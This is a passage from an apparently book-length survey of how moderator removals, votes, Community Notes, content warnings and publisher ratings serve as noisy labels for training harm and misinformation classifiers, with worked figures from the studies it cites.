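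These errors harmed the classifier less than they might have. Pavlopoulos and colleagues tested the best classifier trained on the moderators' decisions. Its AUC was 0.80 on more of those decisions, but 0.85 on the annotators' labels for the same comments. It should have done worse on the annotators' labels if it had mainly learned the moderators' quirks. Many of the errors therefore seem to have been close to random, so they lowered the test score without making the classifier much worse. Training on 1.45 million comments instead of 100,000 also raised the AUC on the annotators' labels from 0.80 to 0.85, as expected in theory if the errors were random.

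This is the most encouraging result for removal labels on any of these sites, but the annotators decided whether to accept or reject a comment, not whether it was harmful. If they and the moderators both rejected harmless comments under the same rule, those rejections would not count as errors.

### Different newspapers, different reasons

In *Datasets of Slovene and Croatian Moderated News Comments*, Ljubešić, Erjavec and Fišer (2018) looked at what deleted comments contained on two news sites. The website of Slovenia's national broadcaster deleted 8.3% of comments, while 24sata, a commercial Croatian newspaper, deleted 1.8%. One annotator read 100 random deleted comments from each site and assigned each comment to one or more categories.

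In the Croatian sample, 42 comments were insults and 14 contained swearing. In the Slovene sample, only 10 were insults and 3 contained swearing, while 37 were "disrespectful" and 19 were ironic. Many of the disrespectful comments were aimed at the broadcaster, its journalists or its moderators. If we count only slander, discrimination, insults, swearing and threats as abuse, between 51 and 75 of the Croatian comments were abusive, compared with at most 30 of the Slovene ones. The Croatian figure is a range because the categories overlap. The Slovene broadcaster, the stricter of the two sites, thus removed milder comments, as we would expect if the commercial Croatian paper removed only the most blatant ones.

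These samples are small, and the annotator read only removed comments, so they can't show how the odds of abuse differ between removed comments and those that stayed up. They suggest that a removal label from 24sata has about twice the precision of one from the Slovene broadcaster.

Moderators at the Croatian newspaper 24sata delete some comments for reasons other than abuse. Shekhar, Pranjić and colleagues, in *Automating News Comment Moderation with Limited Resources*, collected over 60 million comments from 24sata, another Croatian newspaper and the Estonian weekly *Ekspress*. Under 24sata's written rules, moderators should block threats and hate speech, but also advertising, off-topic comments, comments in languages other than Croatian, writing in capitals and arguing with the administrators. The other Croatian paper has similar rules but categorises them differently. Both papers number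 their categories of violation, so a researcher who has these categories could keep only the threats and hate speech as harmful examples. *Ekspress* doesn't record why a comment was removed, so an advertisement and a death threat have the same label.

Zosa, Shekhar and colleagues (2021), in *Not All Comments are Equal*, found that the comments moderators blocked at a Croatian newspaper had features in common, but that their content differed between the newspaper's sections.

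Labels from one newspaper may therefore be of little use at another. For *One Million Posts*, Schabus, Skowron and Trapp (2017) had professional moderators label 11,773 posts from the Austrian newspaper *Der Standard*. Assenmacher and colleagues tested their classifiers on these comments, and the one trained on the German crowd's labels had an AUC of 0.65. A classifier trained on the Austrian labels predicted the German moderators' decisions at close to chance level, but it had only about a thousand usable training examples.

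Annotators have not reread the comments in most of the large news datasets. According to Assenmacher and colleagues, those with over a million comments take their labels from the publishers' own moderators or journalists. Annotators have read the comments mainly in smaller collections. One of the largest of these contains 32,000 deleted comments from Al Jazeera's Arabic site.

### When the label belongs to the year or the user

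A newspaper can also change its standards. The 24sata data begins in 2007, but most of the deleted comments are from 2016 and 2017, after the newspaper decided to moderate more strictly and added a second moderator. An insult from 2012 is therefore much more likely to have the label "harmless" than the same insult from 2017, and a classifier could learn to associate the news topics of 2017 with abuse.

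Some labels reflect who wrote the comment rather than what it says. Ljubešić and colleagues found that deletions at both sites were concentrated among certain users more than chance could explain. This is partly because people who break the rules once tend to do so again, but the sites also deleted everything a user had written when they removed that user. If a man wrote 200 comments about football and was removed for a threat in the last one, the dataset could contain one harmful comment and 199 ordinary ones, all labelled "deleted".

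## Are comments left up harmless, and do moderators agree?

Most comments that Reddit's moderators leave up are harmless, but they also leave up most of the harmful ones. In a set of 97 large forums, about 96% of the comments left up in December 2020 broke none of the norms that nearly all forums share. The other 4% broke at least one, and they made up about nine in ten of all comments that broke these norms. Moderators seldom overrule each other openly, but they often restore comments that a bot has removed.

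### Looking for what moderators missed

In *Measuring the Prevalence of Anti-Social Behavior in Online Communities*, Park, Seering and Bernstein (2022) studied 97 of the 100 forums that Chandrasekharan and colleagues had covered. They focused on eight norms, mostly against abuse, that nearly all of those forums enforce. Comments that break these norms are rare, so they used classifiers to choose which comments people should read.

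As in the earlier study, they trained a classifier for each forum, but they ran all 97 classifiers on random comments that had stayed up. The sample had 5,000 comments per forum from May 2016 to March 2017 and up to 2,000 per forum from the last three weeks of December 2020. They flagged a comment if at least 80 of the classifiers predicted its removal. Trained crowdworkers read a sample of the flagged comments, with three people reading each one, and found that about one in five broke a norm. The first author also read 400 comments that fell below the cut-off and found that about 1% broke a norm.

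The estimate for a forum combines the two groups. In the forum for sharing videos, the classifiers flagged about 25% of comments, so the share of violations was roughly:

0.25 × 0.20 + 0.75 × 0.01 = 0.0575

The full calculation gave 5.95%. The classifiers caught only 87% of this forum's violations by the rough calculation, although the paper's introduction gives their recall as 99%. The estimate accounts for the violations they missed.

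Across all 97 forums, 6.25% of the comments left up in 2016–17 broke a norm, as did 4.28% of those left up in December 2020. The paper's introduction gives higher figures, 6.39% and 4.44%, without explaining why. Both pairs seem to describe the same quantity, because the introduction's "over 16 million" violations is 6.39% of the 252.6 million comments in the first period. The higher figures may come from an earlier run of the analysis. The difference hardly matters, because the margin of error puts the 2020 figure between 2.50% and 6.26%.

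### The 2020 figures per 10,000 comments

Park and colleagues estimate that moderators removed 4.86% of violating comments in 2016–17 and 10.54% in December 2020. They note that leaked Facebook documents gave a similar figure, 3% to 5%, for hate speech on Facebook.

For every 10,000 comments left up in December 2020, 428 broke a norm. These were the 89.46% of violations that moderators missed, so there were 428 / 0.8946 = 478 violations in all, and moderators removed 50 of them. The paper doesn't include the number of other comments they removed. If we apply the overall removal rate of 1.84% that Ye and colleagues found on Reddit, moderators removed 187 comments for every 10,000 they left up.

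| | Breaks a shared norm | Breaks none | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removed | 50 | 137 | 187 |
| Left up | 428 | 9,572 | 10,000 |
| Total | 478 | 9,709 | 10,187 |

The borrowed rate seems about right, since it implies that 27% of removed comments are violations, close to the 28% that readers found offensive in the earlier sample.

As a label for violations, removal has a precision of 27% and a recall of 10.5%. Moderators keep so many more comments than they remove that the kept comments contain more than eight times as many violations as the removed ones, even though 95.7% of kept comments are harmless. A researcher who read 100 kept comments as a check would find about four violations and might well be satisfied with the label "harmless".

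A violation isn't always harmful. The eight norms also cover insulting Reddit, criticising moderators and telling someone they are too sensitive. Some political forums also tolerate inflammatory claims. But the annotators read each comment on its own, so they missed any that were abusive only in context.

### What the missed comments do to training and testing

The missed violations do only limited harm to training if their wording resembles that of the removed ones. Researchers usually train on equal numbers of removed and kept comments. With the figures above, violations would make up 27% of the removed half (a = 0.27) and 4.3% of the kept half (b = 0.043). This is the same as the two-forum problem, with about as much noise, so a classifier with enough data could still rank comments correctly.

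The damage to a test is greater. Suppose a detector flags all 478 violations and nothing else, so its precision and recall should both be 100%. Moderators removed only 50 of those 478 comments, so its measured precision is 50/478, or 10.5%. The test also counts the 137 comments removed for other reasons as misses, so its measured recall is 50/187, or 27%.

If the test set had equal numbers of removed and kept comments, 187 of each, the detector would flag 50 removed comments and about 8 kept ones. Measured precision would rise to 86%, while recall would still be 27%.

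### Which violations stay up

Moderators miss some kinds of violation more often than others. In 2016–17, they removed comments containing misogynistic or vulgar slurs far less often than comments criticising moderators.

| Violation | Share removed, 2016–17 |
|---|---|
| Link to pornography | 34.5% |
| Abuse or criticism of moderators | 26.2% |
| Telling someone they are too sensitive | 12.9% |
| Inflammatory political claim | 4.3% |
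| Misogynistic or vulgar slur | 4.1% |

A classifier that learned these rates perfectly would rank a complaint about the moderators well above a misogynistic slur. Some of the rates are rough, because the annotators read only 776 removed comments from this period, divided among eight categories. Park and colleagues suggest that pornography is easy to catch because a bot can recognise the web address, and that forums may fear punishment from Reddit if they leave it up. By December 2020 moderators were removing 45% of links to pornography, and bigotry had also become one of the most heavily moderated categories.

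Personal attacks were the most common violation among the comments left up. In December 2020 they made up about 62% of these violations, with a wide margin of error (45% to 80%). That is roughly 265 of the 428 in the worked example. Violating comments received about as many direct replies as other comments, so lack of an audience doesn't explain why moderators missed them.

The share of kept comments that break a norm also varies by forum. In 2016–17, it was 0.9% in a strictly moderated history forum and 14.5% in r/politics. Forums with more moderators per comment had fewer violations. Researchers could therefore get more reliable "harmless" examples from strict forums, but a classifier trained on them might learn to judge comments by topic, treating history as harmless and politics as harmful.

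### When people overrule bots

Some comments stay up because a moderator reviewed and approved them. *The Gray Area* (Alipour, Phadke and colleagues, 2026) examines how often such decisions conflict, using the logs of 24 Reddit forums that had chosen to make their moderation public. The logs cover the five years to November 2022 and contain 4.3 million approvals and removals of 3.7 million comments. Bots took 44% of these actions.

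The researchers call a case disputed if at least two moderators, human or bot, made opposite decisions about it. They report that one case in seven is disputed, but their figure of 13.54% is a share of actions. Since each dispute involves at least two actions, at most about 289,000 comments, or 8% of the total, can have been disputed.

In 87% of disputes, a bot acted first and a person acted last. In another 8%, people acted both first and last, so a person took the final action in about 95%. In 93% of the cases where a person followed a bot, the person restored a comment that the bot had removed. The paper also reports that 54% of disputed actions involved only human moderators, which is hard to reconcile with bots having started more than nine in ten disputes.

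Many of the bots' mistakes came from crude word filters. One bot removed a comment containing "europoor", a joking word for Europeans, because the word matched a racism filter. Another removed a comment containing "entrenched" because a filter for transgender topics matched the "tren" in it. People restored many such comments, but in political forums they rarely reversed removals for words like "idiot", even when the user was talking about himself.

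If a moderator takes more than a day to restore a harmless comment, a check after 24 hours labels it harmful. If no moderator ever reviews the comment, the label stays wrong. Removals that a person later reversed made up at most about one in eight of the bots' actions. The rest weren't necessarily correct, since people may never have reviewed them.

Almost 40% of the comments were in the logs only because moderators had put the whole discussion under review. Their labels reflect a decision about the discussion, so every comment in it gets the same label, as happens when comments are labelled by forum.

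The logs can't show how often two moderators would agree if each judged the same comment without knowing the other's decision. Disputes in which people took both the first and last actions affected at most about 0.6% of comments, but a second moderator usually had no reason to look. When one person reversed another's decision, the one who reversed it had been a moderator for 51 days longer on average, a small difference given that moderators' start dates span more than a decade.

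The 24 forums are not typical of Reddit. Their moderators volunteered to publish their logs, and many of the forums are political or controversial, such as r/conspiracy and r/socialism. The researchers also chose forums with at least 250 disputes ending each way, which excluded forums where disputes are rare. They identified bots by their usernames, so they may have counted some bots as people.

### Removals that don't depend on the text

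A larger collection suggests that bots on Reddit mostly enforce rules unrelated to harm. In *Who, Why, and How*, Zhou, Young and colleagues (2026) gathered 11.8 million messages from 2021 to 2025 telling users why moderators had removed something. Bots sent 86% of them. About 55% of the bots' messages cited a problem with the account, such as being too new or having too little karma, Reddit's tally of the votes a user has received. Only 0.5% of the bots' messages cited harmful or illegal content, compared with about 5% of those from personal and shared moderator accounts.

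These figures leave out removals without an explanation, and moderators may be less inclined to explain a removal to someone who has just posted a threat. The researchers also sorted the reasons by keyword, so some insults may be in the category for general rule violations. Even so, the collection contains 5.6 million removals that bots made for stated reasons other than the comment or post itself. For example, if a new user and an established user post the same recipe, the bot removes only the new user's.

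This may help explain a result from Alipour and colleagues. They gave six language models each comment along with the forum's name, description and rules, and asked whether the comment should stay up. They then compared the answers with the final decisions in the log for 24,000 cases, half of them disputed. The scores are F1 averaged over the two possible decisions, and tossing a coin would score about 0.5.

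| Who made the decisions | Scores of the six models |
|---|---|
| People only, no dispute | 0.58–0.61 |
| At least one bot, disputed | 0.56–0.60 |
| People only, disputed | 0.39–0.52 |
| At least one bot, no dispute | 0.38–0.51 |

The models did no better than chance on disputes between people. They did just as badly on bot decisions that nobody had challenged, as we would expect if many of those decisions depended on the account. Even on undisputed human decisions, they did only slightly better than chance.

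The models included GPT-5 Mini and Gemini Flash, small commercial models that are now well behind the best. Alipour and colleagues argue that better models may not be enough, because disputes between people were also harder to predict for a classifier trained on the moderators' decisions. That seems right for removals that depend on the age of an account, but it is less certain for ambiguous jokes and trolling, where a model given the rest of the conversation might do better.

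### Users whom moderators stop tolerating

Human moderators also take the author into account. Cheng, Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and Leskovec (2015), in *Antisocial Behavior in Online Discussion Communities*, examined nearly 40 million comments on CNN, the political site Breitbart and the gaming site IGN. They compared users whom moderators eventually banned with equally active users who were never banned. Moderators deleted a growing share of the banned users' comments over time, while the deletion rate for the other users hardly changed.

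Part of the reason was that the banned users' comments got worse. Crowdworkers rated comments on CNN for appropriateness from 1 to 5, and the average for these users fell from 3.0 at the start of their time on the site to 2.3 at the end. To find out whether moderators had also become less tolerant, Cheng and colleagues trained a classifier on such ratings. They used it to pair comments of similar predicted quality, one from the first tenth of a user's comments and one from the last tenth. For banned users, moderators on all three sites were more likely to delete the later comment, but timing made no significant difference for other users.

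The classifier's AUC was only 0.70, so the pairing was rough. Some of the later comments may have been worse in ways that the classifier didn't detect, especially those by banned users, whose comments deteriorated most. But it would be surprising if moderators ignored a user's record. On CNN, the average banned user had written 264 comments, and moderators had already deleted 124 of them.

Labels based on removal can therefore mark the same sentence as harmful when a known troublemaker posts it and harmless when a newcomer does. Moderation may also affect what people write next. Users who had at least four of their first five comments deleted later wrote worse comments than users who started out equally well but had at most one deleted.

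### When the platform changes its rules

On January 7, 2025, Meta rewrote the hate speech rule for Facebook, Instagram and Threads and renamed it "hateful conduct". Schneider (2025) reported in *Meta removes many hate speech protections* that the new version explicitly permits "allegations of mental illness or abnormality when based on gender or sexual orientation". Fortune (2025) explained that users could now call gay people mentally ill, while Holocaust denial and blackface remained forbidden. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) describes the January announcement as steps to allow more speech.

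If Meta removed a post calling gay people mentally ill in 2024 and left up an identical one in 2025, a dataset covering both years would label the first harmful and the second harmless. A classifier trained on posts made after the change in moderation would learn to label such insults harmless.

The 2025 rewrite was unusually large, but Meta often makes smaller changes. Its change log for the old rule lists 25 versions between May 2018 and February 2024, about one every three months. The current rule, *Hateful conduct*, protects immigrants only from "the most severe attacks", so the remark about the bakery on Mill Street would probably stay up on Facebook too.

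Platforms have continued to adjust their rules since then. In March 2026, Meta announced in *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) that it would remove content about QAnon, a conspiracy theory, and Antifa, a far-left movement, if it also contained signs of a threat. In *Sharing our latest Transparency Report and Rule 1 Updates*, posted on Reddit, ailewu announced changes to the site's first rule and gave its figures for the second half of 2025.

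A label can also change on appeal. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, ruled in *AI Video Faking UK Politician’s Immigration Views* that a fake video of a local politician was hate speech against refugees. Meta had decided to leave the video up, so a researcher who collected it before the ruling would have labelled it harmless.

People can apply the same rule differently over time. At the end of 2025, Meta's estimate of the share of Instagram views containing nudity or sexual activity rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%. Meta attributed the apparent increase to better training for the reviewers who label samples and to changes in how they work. It also said that its next reports would reflect the use of AI in these measurements. Any change in the figures for the first half of 2026, which Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) covers, could therefore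 come from the new method rather than from what people posted.

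## What do votes and users' own tags say about harm?

Moderators act on only a small share of comments, but any reader can vote. A low vote score is still weak evidence that a comment is harmful, because the score also depends on who saw the comment, when they saw it and how earlier readers voted. Ratings work better when a platform asks a narrower question and looks for agreement between people who usually disagree, as X does with its Community Notes, but this method leaves most posts unlabelled. The content warnings that users add to their own posts hardly match toxicity scores.

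### What goes into a vote score

A Reddit comment starts with one point, gains one for each upvote and loses one for each downvote. Reddit asks users to vote on whether the comment contributes to the conversation and is on topic. *Tracking Patterns in Toxicity and Antisocial Behavior Over User Lifetimes* (Blumer and Kleinberg, 2024) points out that nobody enforces this, and that users sometimes vote on whether they agree. Users also upvote good jokes, even cruel ones.

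Blumer and Kleinberg used votes as one of two measures of antisocial behaviour in 123 million Reddit comments. They counted a comment as downvoted if its score was zero or lower. This measure doesn't distinguish a comment that one reader disliked from one that divided hundreds of readers, since a comment with one downvote and no other votes has a score of zero, and so does a comment with 300 upvotes and 301 downvotes.

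Blumer and Kleinberg averaged the scores over many comments, where these differences matter less. Downvotes and a program's toxicity scores showed similar trends. Users who joined Reddit in its early years behaved better the longer they stayed, while later users behaved worse, although the change came around 2013 by toxicity scores and 2015 by downvotes. So votes may be a reasonable measure of how large groups behave, but these trends don't show that a particular downvoted comment is harmful.

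A comment may also have a neutral score because hardly anybody read it. *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments* (Glenski and Weninger, 2016) found that most Reddit comments never received a vote. By default, Reddit showed only the top 200 comments under a post, so a threat further down could easily keep the one point it started with.

Votes also depend on the audience. The comment about the Mill Street bakery had forty upvotes because its readers shared the author's contempt. *Testing Hypotheses from the Social Approval Theory of Online Hate* (2025) looked for this pattern in 110 million messages from Parler, a social network popular with American conservatives. Upvotes and toxicity were unrelated for posts, but for comments, users who received more upvotes tended to be more toxic. The comment result compares users rather than individual comments, but the findings suggest that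 a vote label from Parler would be useless for posts and might be backwards for comments.

Researchers also use minimum vote scores to clean datasets such as Fakeddit, a collection of misleading Reddit posts, and to choose web pages for training language models. They use these scores as a rough filter for quality, not as a label for harm.

### What one planted vote can do

*Social Influence Bias* (Muchnik et al., 2013) reported an experiment on a news site similar to Reddit. According to MIT News, it covered 101,281 comments over five months. The researchers randomly assigned each comment to receive an upvote, a downvote or no vote from them. Because the planted votes didn't depend on the comments' content, any later difference between the groups had to come from those votes.

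In one experiment, the next person to see a comment with a planted upvote was 32% more likely to upvote it, and its final rating was 25% higher on average. A planted downvote attracted more downvotes, but it also led other readers to correct it with upvotes, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. Taylor (2013), one of the experimenters, concluded in a summary, *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, that high or low ratings do not necessarily reflect quality.

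Glenski and Weninger ran a similar experiment on Reddit itself, with about 93,000 posts and 96,000 comments, and got different results.

| Planted vote | Comments on the news site | Reddit posts | Reddit comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upvote | 25% higher | 11% higher | No clear change in the average |
| Downvote | No clear change | 5% lower | 37% lower |

The difference may come from how the sites order comments. The news site listed them by time, while Reddit ranks them by votes, so an early downvote can push a comment out of the 200 that readers see. A few very popular comments also strongly affect these averages. If an ordinary Reddit comment gets no other votes, a single downvote lowers its score from one to zero, which is enough to decide its label under Blumer and Kleinberg's rule.

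The resulting label errors are unlikely to be random, because real first voters vote according to their opinions. On the news site, a planted upvote also had an effect in politics, business, and culture and society, but not in economics or IT, so a classifier trained on such labels could again mistake a topic for harm.

### A hate label that multiplies by votes

In *Predicting Hateful Discussions on Reddit using Graph Transformer Networks and Communal Context*, Hebert, Golab and Cohen (2023) wanted to predict which comments would lead to hateful discussions. They collected 333,487 discussions from four Reddit forums, including r/The_Donald and r/politics. These were too many to label by hand, so they calculated the labels from votes and the output of a language model trained on HateXplain, the dataset whose annotators disagreed on nearly half of the posts.

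The language model gives each comment a hate score, which the researchers rescaled to run from −0.7 (harmless) to 1.5 (hateful). The part of the label that concerns the comment itself is:

0.25 × hate score × vote score

They add the same product for the comment it replies to, plus a quarter of the label of each direct reply. They then sort the totals into five classes: below 0, 0 to 5, 6 to 20, 21 to 500, and above 500.

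Hebert and colleagues reasoned that hate does more damage when a community encourages it, so popular hate should get a higher label than unpopular hate. Multiplying gives odd results, though, because the product of two negative numbers is positive. The table uses invented comments and leaves out what the surrounding discussion would add.

| Comment | Hate score | Vote score | Result | Class (0–4) |
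|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful and popular | 1.5 | 28 | 10.5 | 2 |
| Harmless and disliked | −0.7 | −60 | 10.5 | 2 |
| Hateful and disliked | 1.5 | −28 | −10.5 | 0 |
| Harmless and popular | −0.7 | 60 | −10.5 | 0 |
| Hateful, with few votes | 1.5 | 10 | 3.75 | 1 |
| Barely suspicious, with many votes | 0.1 | 2,000 | 50 | 3 |

A racist joke with 28 points gets the same label as a polite correction that a fan club has voted down to −60. According to the paper, this is intended, and it makes some sense if the aim is to find comments that provoke people. It is harder to defend putting a hateful comment that readers voted down in the lowest class, along with popular harmless ones. The last two rows show that popularity can also outweigh a comment's content.

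One of the paper's examples shows the influence of the surrounding discussion. Somebody in r/politics joked that the next Republican candidate would only grunt and throw feces, and another user replied, "I think we can go dumber". Both comments are in the highest class, although the reply attacks nobody when read alone.

Hebert and colleagues gave their classifier each comment's vote score and a representation of its text from the same language model that had produced the hate scores. The classifier therefore had two of the main ingredients of the label, though not the replies hidden from it. Its average squared error was 1.07, compared with 1.49 for an earlier method, but the error measures how closely it reproduced the label formula, not how well it recognised hate.

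The researchers also doubled the weight of each part of the formula in turn and found similar errors, from 0.99 to 1.20. This shows that the alternative labels were about equally easy to predict, but not that any of them were right. Hebert and colleagues write that, ideally, people would annotate the data.

### Helpful replies and harmless ones

Votes are more useful for comparing two answers to the same question. The Stanford Human Preferences dataset contains 385,563 pairs of Reddit replies, each labelled with the reply users preferred. It is mainly meant for training reward models, the programs that score a chatbot's answers during training.

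The dataset's builders had to deal with timing, because early replies get more exposure and therefore tend to get more votes. They used a pair only if the later reply had the higher score. Suppose one reply to a cooking question appears at nine o'clock and has 12 points, and another appears at eleven and has 30. The second reply won despite its late start, so the pair goes into the dataset. If the nine o'clock reply had 30 points and the later one 12, the builders would leave the pair out, because the early start might explain the difference. (One line of the dataset's description reverses this rule, but the explanation and the data fields make the intended order clear.)

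This removes the most obvious advantage of timing, but not the influence of earlier votes. The later reply might have received a lucky upvote in its first minute, then more upvotes from readers who saw its score. The builders acknowledge this, citing the experiment by Muchnik et al., and warn that users might have preferred different replies if they had voted without seeing the scores.

The replies come from 18 large forums on subjects such as cooking, law and physics, where people ask questions and value helpful answers. To limit harmful text, the builders chose well-moderated forums with policies against harassment and bigotry. Both replies in a pair also need at least two points, so somebody must have upvoted each of them. The lower-scoring reply is therefore usually a decent answer that readers liked less, rather than an abusive one.

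The builders say the dataset is unsuitable for reducing harm because it contains too little toxic text to train a good toxicity detector and its labels represent helpfulness. A helpful reply can still be harmful. If somebody asks how to read a partner's private messages, precise instructions are more helpful to that person than a refusal, but also more harmful. A reward model trained only on helpfulness would score the instructions higher. For harm labels, the builders recommend a dataset from Anthropic, in which people compared chatbot replies for harmlessness. They add that the preferred reply in their own dataset isn't necessarily more accurate.

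A language model trained on the pairs predicted the preferred reply 72% to 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Accuracy ranged from 65% to 80% across forums, and the builders warn that a model trained on one subject works poorly on an unrelated one. So a program can learn a pattern from the votes, but part of that pattern is local taste. Stanford NLP's *SHP-2*, a larger successor, adds votes from the question-and-answer network Stack Exchange.

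### Notes that people with different views find helpful

Community Notes is a programme on X in which volunteers write short corrections to posts they think are misleading. Other volunteers rate the notes, and X shows a note to everyone if it gets enough support. A displayed note can serve as a label for misinformation. Like a vote label, it comes from users' ratings, but users rate the note rather than the post.

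At first, X used a majority rule. Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri (2026), in *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation*, describe how X replaced it in February 2022, because volunteers tended to support notes by people who shared their politics and reject those by opponents. The new method, called a *bridging algorithm*, predicts each rating from four parts:

rating = general average + rater's leniency + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

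The algorithm estimates people's viewpoints from their past ratings, by finding those who often disagree, without labels for who is on the left or right. According to *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs, 2026), it penalises large values for helpfulness five times as heavily as large values for viewpoint, so it attributes ratings to viewpoint as far as it can before attributing them to helpfulness. X displays a note if the remaining helpfulness score is at least 0.40.

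In a simplified example, a "helpful" rating counts as 1 and an "unhelpful" one as 0. Raters have a viewpoint of +1 or −1, the first two parts of the formula add up to 0.3, and there are no penalties. Twenty people rate each of two notes:

| | Raters on side +1 who find it helpful | Raters on side −1 who find it helpful | Total | Helpfulness in the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note A | 18 of 18 | 0 of 2 | 90% | 0.2 |
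| Note B | 8 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 80% | 0.5 |

Raters on one side give note A a 1, and raters on the other give it a 0. The formula fits these ratings exactly if the note's viewpoint is 0.5 and the other parts add up to 0.5, which leaves 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2 for helpfulness. Note B has the same support on both sides, so its viewpoint is zero and its helpfulness is 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5. The bridging algorithm therefore shows only note B, whereas the majority rule, which required 84% support, would have shown only note A.

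Such agreement is harder to fake than a majority, but it is less clear that the change improved the notes. Bertani and colleagues had ten people judge 160 notes, half from before the change and half from after. The later notes scored higher on average, but the difference was not statistically significant. The algorithm also places everyone on a single line, which suits American politics. *Algorithmic resolution of crowd-sourced moderation on X in polarized settings across countries* (2025) notes that whether this works in other countries is still largely unexplored.

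### Most notes never appear

X publishes the notes and ratings, so researchers can build large datasets from them. *Request a Note* (2025) reran the algorithm and got the same status as X for 99.7% of notes. Chuai and colleagues used 437,396 notes on 233,908 posts, written between late 2022 and mid-2024. X displayed only 10.0% of the notes, and 30.2% of those later lost their status and disappeared, so about 7% of all the notes stayed up.

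More recent figures are similar. R Street's *AI Writers on Community Notes* found that X displayed 8.9% of human-written notes and 18.0% of AI-written notes between September 2025 and March 2026. X has allowed AI systems to write notes since 2025, but human volunteers still rate them. Most of the notes that X didn't display got no verdict either way, because they had too few ratings or support from only one side. Among human-written notes that got a verdict, 68.5% were approved, which implies that only about 13% of human-written notes got one.

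A post without a visible note may therefore be accurate, or it may be false and lack a note that enough people have rated. Treating such posts as accurate would cause the same problem as treating every comment that moderators left up as harmless. A researcher should also check whether a displayed note calls the post misleading, because 17.6% of human-written notes explain that a post is *not* misleading. *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd* (2025) reports that X locks a note's status after two weeks, so labels copied before then may become outdated.

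Coverage also depends on the subject. R Street found that X displayed 5.7% of human-written notes on politics and 11.2% of those on celebrities and entertainment. Chuai and colleagues found that displayed notes were more likely to disappear from posts about politics or health. Training data built from these labels would contain relatively few examples of the false claims that people argue about most.

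### Who gets the notes

Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2025), in *Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation*, examined 218,382 English-language notes that called a post misleading. They treated a post as misleading if its note was rated helpful, and inferred each poster's party mainly from the accounts they followed.

| | Posts by Republicans | Posts by Democrats |
|---|---|---|
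| Share of proposed notes | 60.1% | 39.9% |
| Proposed notes rated helpful | 10.4% | 6.8% |
| Share of helpful notes | 69.8% | 30.2% |

Republicans received 2.3 times as many helpful notes as Democrats. Posting volume doesn't explain the gap, because Democrats posted more than Republicans in a random sample of tweets. Renault and colleagues argue that a surplus of Democratic volunteers can't explain it either. Such a surplus might produce more notes on Republican posts, but the bridging algorithm should then reduce the gap, and the gap was wider among helpful notes than among proposed ones.

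This is good evidence against the simplest explanation, that one party outvoted the other. But the algorithm can only score notes that somebody has written. If volunteers overlook some misleading posts by Democrats, or write worse notes on them, those posts will be missing from the labels. Chuai and colleagues, writing after this study, say it is still an open question whether such gaps come from biased selection or from real differences in misinformation. Even if the difference is real, a classifier trained on the notes could learn to treat Republican vocabulary as a sign of falsehood.

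### Warnings that authors add themselves

Users sometimes label their own posts with a content warning, which tells readers that a post may be sensitive. In *Toxicity in the Decentralized Web and the Potential for Model Sharing*, Bin Zia, Raman and colleagues (2022) studied these warnings on Pleroma, software for running small social networks that connect to each other and to Mastodon, a similar system. The researchers hoped the warnings could spare the volunteers who run the servers from labelling posts by hand.

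They compared the warnings with scores from Perspective, Google's toxicity detector, on the 30 largest servers. About 5.4% of posts had a warning, and Perspective rated 12.15% as toxic. Kappa was 0.01, so the warnings and the toxicity ratings agreed hardly more than they would by chance.

Bin Zia and colleagues then trained two simple classifiers for each server, one on the warnings and one on the Perspective scores. Those trained on warnings mostly had an average F1 of 0.6 or less, while those trained on Perspective scores averaged 0.84. The researchers tested each classifier on the kind of label it was trained on, so the difference shows that warnings are harder to predict from a post's words, not that classifiers trained on them are worse at finding harm.

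Perspective's scores also come from a program that uses only the text and always applies the same standard, so another program can easily learn to imitate them, including their mistakes. Users, by contrast, add warnings to their posts for different reasons, and some added them to news about war, which is distressing but not abusive. A warning may also refer to a picture, which a text classifier can't process. People who insult others have little reason to warn readers, so warnings are probably a better guide to upsetting subjects than to abuse.

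The Perspective scores are a doubtful standard for some servers. Perspective rated 80.7% of posts on one adult-themed server as toxic, mainly because its users talked about sex. That server's administrators would probably disagree. Bin Zia and colleagues used Perspective's scores in place of administrators' decisions, but they acknowledge that administrators may define toxicity differently.

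## Does a source's reputation show whether an article is false?

A site's reputation is good evidence of how reliable the site is overall, but it can't show whether a particular article is false. Poorly rated sites reprint accurate reports from news agencies, and people use accurate articles from respected newspapers to support misleading claims. Classifiers trained on publisher labels also tend to recognise publishers, so they do much worse on sites that weren't in their training data.

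### One rating for everything a site publishes

Community Notes leave most posts without a verdict, but a publisher label covers every article from a rated site. To build the NELA-GT-2018 dataset, Nørregaard and colleagues checked each outlet's feed twice a day for ten months and saved the new articles. They copied the outlets' ratings from assessment sites and did not judge individual articles. To get binary labels, a researcher chooses one of these ratings and uses it to sort the outlets into reliable and unreliable.

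The ratings measure different things. NewsGuard's journalists check nine criteria worth 100 points in total. Media Bias/Fact Check, another assessment site, grades outlets for factual reporting and political bias. The Pew Research Center's figures only show which political groups trust an outlet.

Besides the cost of checking articles, Nørregaard and colleagues give two reasons for using such ratings. Fact-checkers concentrate on articles that get a lot of attention, so a dataset of checked articles leaves out most of what a misleading site publishes. A site can also mislead through slanted wording or missing context, without making a claim that a fact-checker could refute. The second reason is a good one, but it means that the label "unreliable" covers much more than false articles.

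The label can also be wrong. Zhou, Elfardy and colleagues (2021), in *Hidden Biases in Unreliable News Detection Datasets*, give the example of a *Daily Mail* report that Roy Moore, a failed Senate candidate, was suing the comedian Sacha Baron Cohen for $95 million. The article is labelled "unreliable" because Media Bias/Fact Check gives the *Daily Mail* a low rating for factual reporting, but they judged it reliable and very similar to what sites such as the BBC published that day.

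If two sites with opposite ratings publish the same report, one copy is labelled "reliable" and the other "unreliable", although they are equally true. This probably happens often, because outlets copy from each other. *Different Spirals of Sameness* (2019) examined copying among 194 sources and found that some mix mainstream news with conspiracy news. *Tracking the Takes and Trajectories of English-Language News Narratives* (2025) lists the *Daily Mail* among the sites that both reliable and unreliable sites most often take stories from.

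### A million posts labelled by theme

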